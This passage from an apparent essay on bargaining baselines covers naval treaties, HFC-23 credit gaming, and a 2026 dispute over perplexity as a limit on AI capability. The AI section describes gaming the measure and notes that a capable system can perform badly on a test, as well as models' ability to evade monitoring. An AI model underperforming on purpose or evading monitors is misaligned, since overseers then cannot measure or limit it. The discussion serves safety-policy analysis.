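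The battleship *Mutsu* caused particular trouble. The Japanese navy commissioned it on 24 October 1921, 19 days before the conference opened, but Hughes's plan listed it as an unfinished ship to be scrapped. Japan had begun building the ship in 1918, too early to have done so to influence the conference, but it did have a reason to finish quickly. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and gave up an older ship. To restore the balance, the treaty let the United States complete two more battleships in exchange for two old ones, and let Britain build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each. The limits rose to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan.

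Arguing over one ship therefore left all three navies with stronger fleets than Hughes had proposed. Even so, the argument was small compared with the building race it helped to end. Hughes's plan would have scrapped almost 1.9 million tons of finished and unfinished ships, and the limits rose by only 5 per cent. Japan accepted 60 per cent partly in exchange for something else it valued, a promise that the powers would not add fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

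The choice of measure also affected the parties differently. 1914-1918-online judges that Britain fared worst under Hughes's ratio. Many of its ships were ageing, and a ton of old battleship counted as much as a ton of new one. Afterwards, the powers competed to build cruisers just small enough to escape the limits on capital ships. A baseline that counts only some kinds of capacity leaves the parties free to compete in the others.

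### Manipulating the measure

A party can also change what a measuring instrument records without disputing the date or the principle. Carbon credits gave factories an unusually strong reason to do this. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a project in a developing country earned credits for reducing its emissions below a baseline of what it would otherwise have emitted. Some of the most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits because it counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

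A factory could therefore earn more by producing more waste. Suppose a factory made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year and had 150 tonnes of waste gas to destroy, or 1.5 per cent of its output. By running less efficiently and raising the waste to 3 per cent, it could destroy 300 tonnes and earn another 1.8 million credits, worth about 18 million euros at 10 euros each. The legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that HFC-23 credits would be worth 4.7 billion euros by 2012, while destroying the gas would cost less than 100 million.

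The regulators tried to prevent this with a kind of frozen baseline. They admitted only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, capped the production that could earn credits at a past level, and counted waste only up to 3 per cent of production. These rules kept companies from building new plants to earn credits, but they still had a reason to produce as much waste at existing plants as the limits allowed. The regulators later cut the waste limit to 1 per cent.

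Similar projects in Russia lacked such limits. In 2015, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported that every Russian project destroying HFC-23 or SF6, another potent gas, increased its waste to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits by doing so. Of these cases, this one supports the objection most strongly, because the projects produced real waste to earn credits. It also supports the remedy, because the factories responded to whether extra waste would count toward those credits.

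#### A yardstick for limits on AI

In late 2026, AI companies were disputing which measure to use for limits on how capable AI systems may become. Like parties dividing a gain, they had to agree on a measure that each could influence.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, for this purpose. Pachocki argued that it would let developers compare models and set shared safety standards. Developers would agree not to cross a perplexity limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a company would reach the limit when its model's score fell far enough.

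The score depends on how a model divides text into tokens, the short pieces that it predicts one at a time. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 100. If the first divides the passage into 125 tokens, its average error per token, or log-perplexity, is 0.8. If the second divides it into 160 tokens, its average is 0.625. Only the second would have fallen below a limit of 0.7.

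In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the threshold. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment would be easy. Davidmanheim objected that in a good-faith effort to agree on a rule, the other parties should not have to explain why fairness requires an adjustment.

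The choice of text matters too. OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models, but Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that it measured them on data from its own codebase. A common limit would need a test that no company could choose to suit itself. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) suggests first tracking changes within each company's own family of models, which would be useful even if nobody could yet compare the companies.

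Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks to using perplexity as a limit. One is that perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code.

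凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a better pretraining score than o3 but a lower overall score, 137 compared with 149. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 is the weaker model.

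Kaplan's second objection was that a company could easily make its model's score worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A very capable model could give zero probability to any text containing the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice this, but a company might also change how its model divides text or what it trains the model to predict, and have ordinary reasons for doing so. It could then be unclear what counts as gaming the measure.

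The third drawback is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, much as the navies moved to cruisers. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning may carry a greater risk of producing AI systems that depart from human intentions. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress such a move would still allow. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity has risen about half as fast as ability at the frontier. If the same were true of the leading companies, a fixed limit on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that the same would be true of them, especially once they could improve their models in no other way.

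Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit if a reasonable third party administers it. They expect people to notice the worst abuses and improve the standard over time. Kaplan would keep perplexity but also track models' overall abilities after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of these at once, though there would be more measures to argue about.

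A company facing a limit wants to look weak, while a party arguing over the baseline for dividing gains usually wants to look strong. Looking weak is often easier, since a capable system can perform badly on a test but an army can't win a demonstration battle with weapons it doesn't have. A designer of settlements can therefore require a party that claims a high no-deal payoff to demonstrate it, though demonstrating a weapon may itself cause harm.

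### Disagreement over the rule

Even if the parties agree on a baseline, they may disagree over the division rule. In the land example, a lone armed party would get 62.7 under the split-the-surplus rule and 53.2 under the equal sacrifice rule. The parties could adopt a second rule for choosing between these two, but they would have to agree on that rule too, and so on without end.

The ROSE value, which averages what each party could extract by going first, has this problem when the parties cannot pay each other, because some games then have several ROSE points, each favouring a different party. Diffractor suggests treating the choice among them as a new bargaining problem and applying the same method to it. If the new problem also has several solutions, the parties bargain again. In each round, each party first secures what it would get from the remaining solution that is worst for it, so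 each round leaves less to dispute.

The land example's frontier shows how quickly this might work. Suppose one proposal gives A 60 and B 37.4, and the other reverses the two, so that the parties are 22.6 apart. If they would otherwise toss a coin between the proposals, each expects 48.7. Neither should then accept less, and any agreement that meets this condition gives each party between 48.7 and 51.3. The disagreement has shrunk to about 2.6, and repeating the procedure shrinks it to about 0.03. By the contest formula, the parties would spend about 11.3 on the first dispute, 1.3 on the second and almost nothing on the third.

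This works only if both parties accept the coin toss as the fallback. A commenter objected that the rounds approach full agreement without reaching it, and that one obstinate player could threaten to destroy everything to avoid losing even a tiny amount. Diffractor replied that a party can at least act so that an obstinate opponent does not gain. Suppose A thinks 50 each is fair and neither party is armed, but B insists on 60. If A refuses slightly more than a quarter of the time, B averages less than the 50 it would get from an equal split. If B insists on only 52, A needs to refuse just over 6 per cent of the time. When the disagreement is small, A can therefore keep B from gaining with little risk of a breakdown, which supports shrinking the stake first.

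A still loses by refusing, and B may not believe that A will refuse. Diffractor has not proved that the repeated rounds converge in general, and is unsure what the fallback should be with more than two parties. John Harsanyi earlier proposed a similar second round for choosing among several solutions. He also thought that in a large group, an agreement might last simply because nobody could calculate a better one.

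#### Choosing among safe Pareto improvements

Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) avoid part of this difficulty, because the parties don't have to agree on a fair division to use one. But many changes may be better for both parties than a conflict, and each may insist on the one it prefers. This is the SPI selection problem, which DiGiovanni lists among the main reasons parties might fail to adopt an SPI.

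In the dispute over a territory worth 100, war would leave A with 45 and B with 25. Any lottery that gives A between a 45 and a 75 per cent chance of getting the territory is at least as good as war for both, so they have up to 30 to argue over. Equal parties competing for the whole 30 would spend a total of 15, half of what the lottery saves them. In this model, the dispute cannot use up the whole saving, because neither side can make the other accept less than it would get from war. But if spending sways the decision more strongly, with r equal to 2, they would spend the full 30.

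DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a fallback, the Pareto meet minimum, which limits the damage from such a disagreement but does not bring the parties to full agreement.

AI systems that can make binding commitments might find it harder to agree on a baseline. In an example from DiGiovanni, two systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could have promised to withdraw its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But each might fear that the other would exploit such a promise by demanding more, and so make its own commitment unconditional. The same could happen if each locked in its preferred baseline.

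#### AI systems with different ideas of fairness

Parties can disagree over rules even when none of them is seeking an advantage. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) consider companies that train AI agents separately and then let them interact. One agent may have learned to maximise the total payoff and another to avoid inequality. Both aims are reasonable and treat the parties impartially, but they can lead to incompatible actions.

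The experiments used simple agents that learned to play small games by trial and error. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In games with several ways to cooperate, they did slightly worse if they used the same standard of fairness and much worse if they used different standards. In one game, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. Collecting shared coins together gave the largest total but benefited one agent more, so an agent that aimed for equality sometimes let the other agent take coins alone. An agent that aimed only for the largest total sometimes misclassified this as cheating and punished it.

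Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a list of acceptable norms instead of one. Before punishing an opponent, an agent checked whether the opponent was following another norm on its own list, and if so, the agent chose again which norm to follow. The agents learned to cooperate, failing only when their lists had no norm in common.

Flexible agents can be exploited. If one agent accepts either norm and its opponent accepts only the norm the opponent prefers, they will always follow the opponent's norm. Each developer therefore has a reason to shorten its agent's list of acceptable norms, and if both do, the lists may no longer overlap. The agents in these experiments also knew each other's payoffs, whereas a real party could misstate its payoffs to make its preferred norm look fair.
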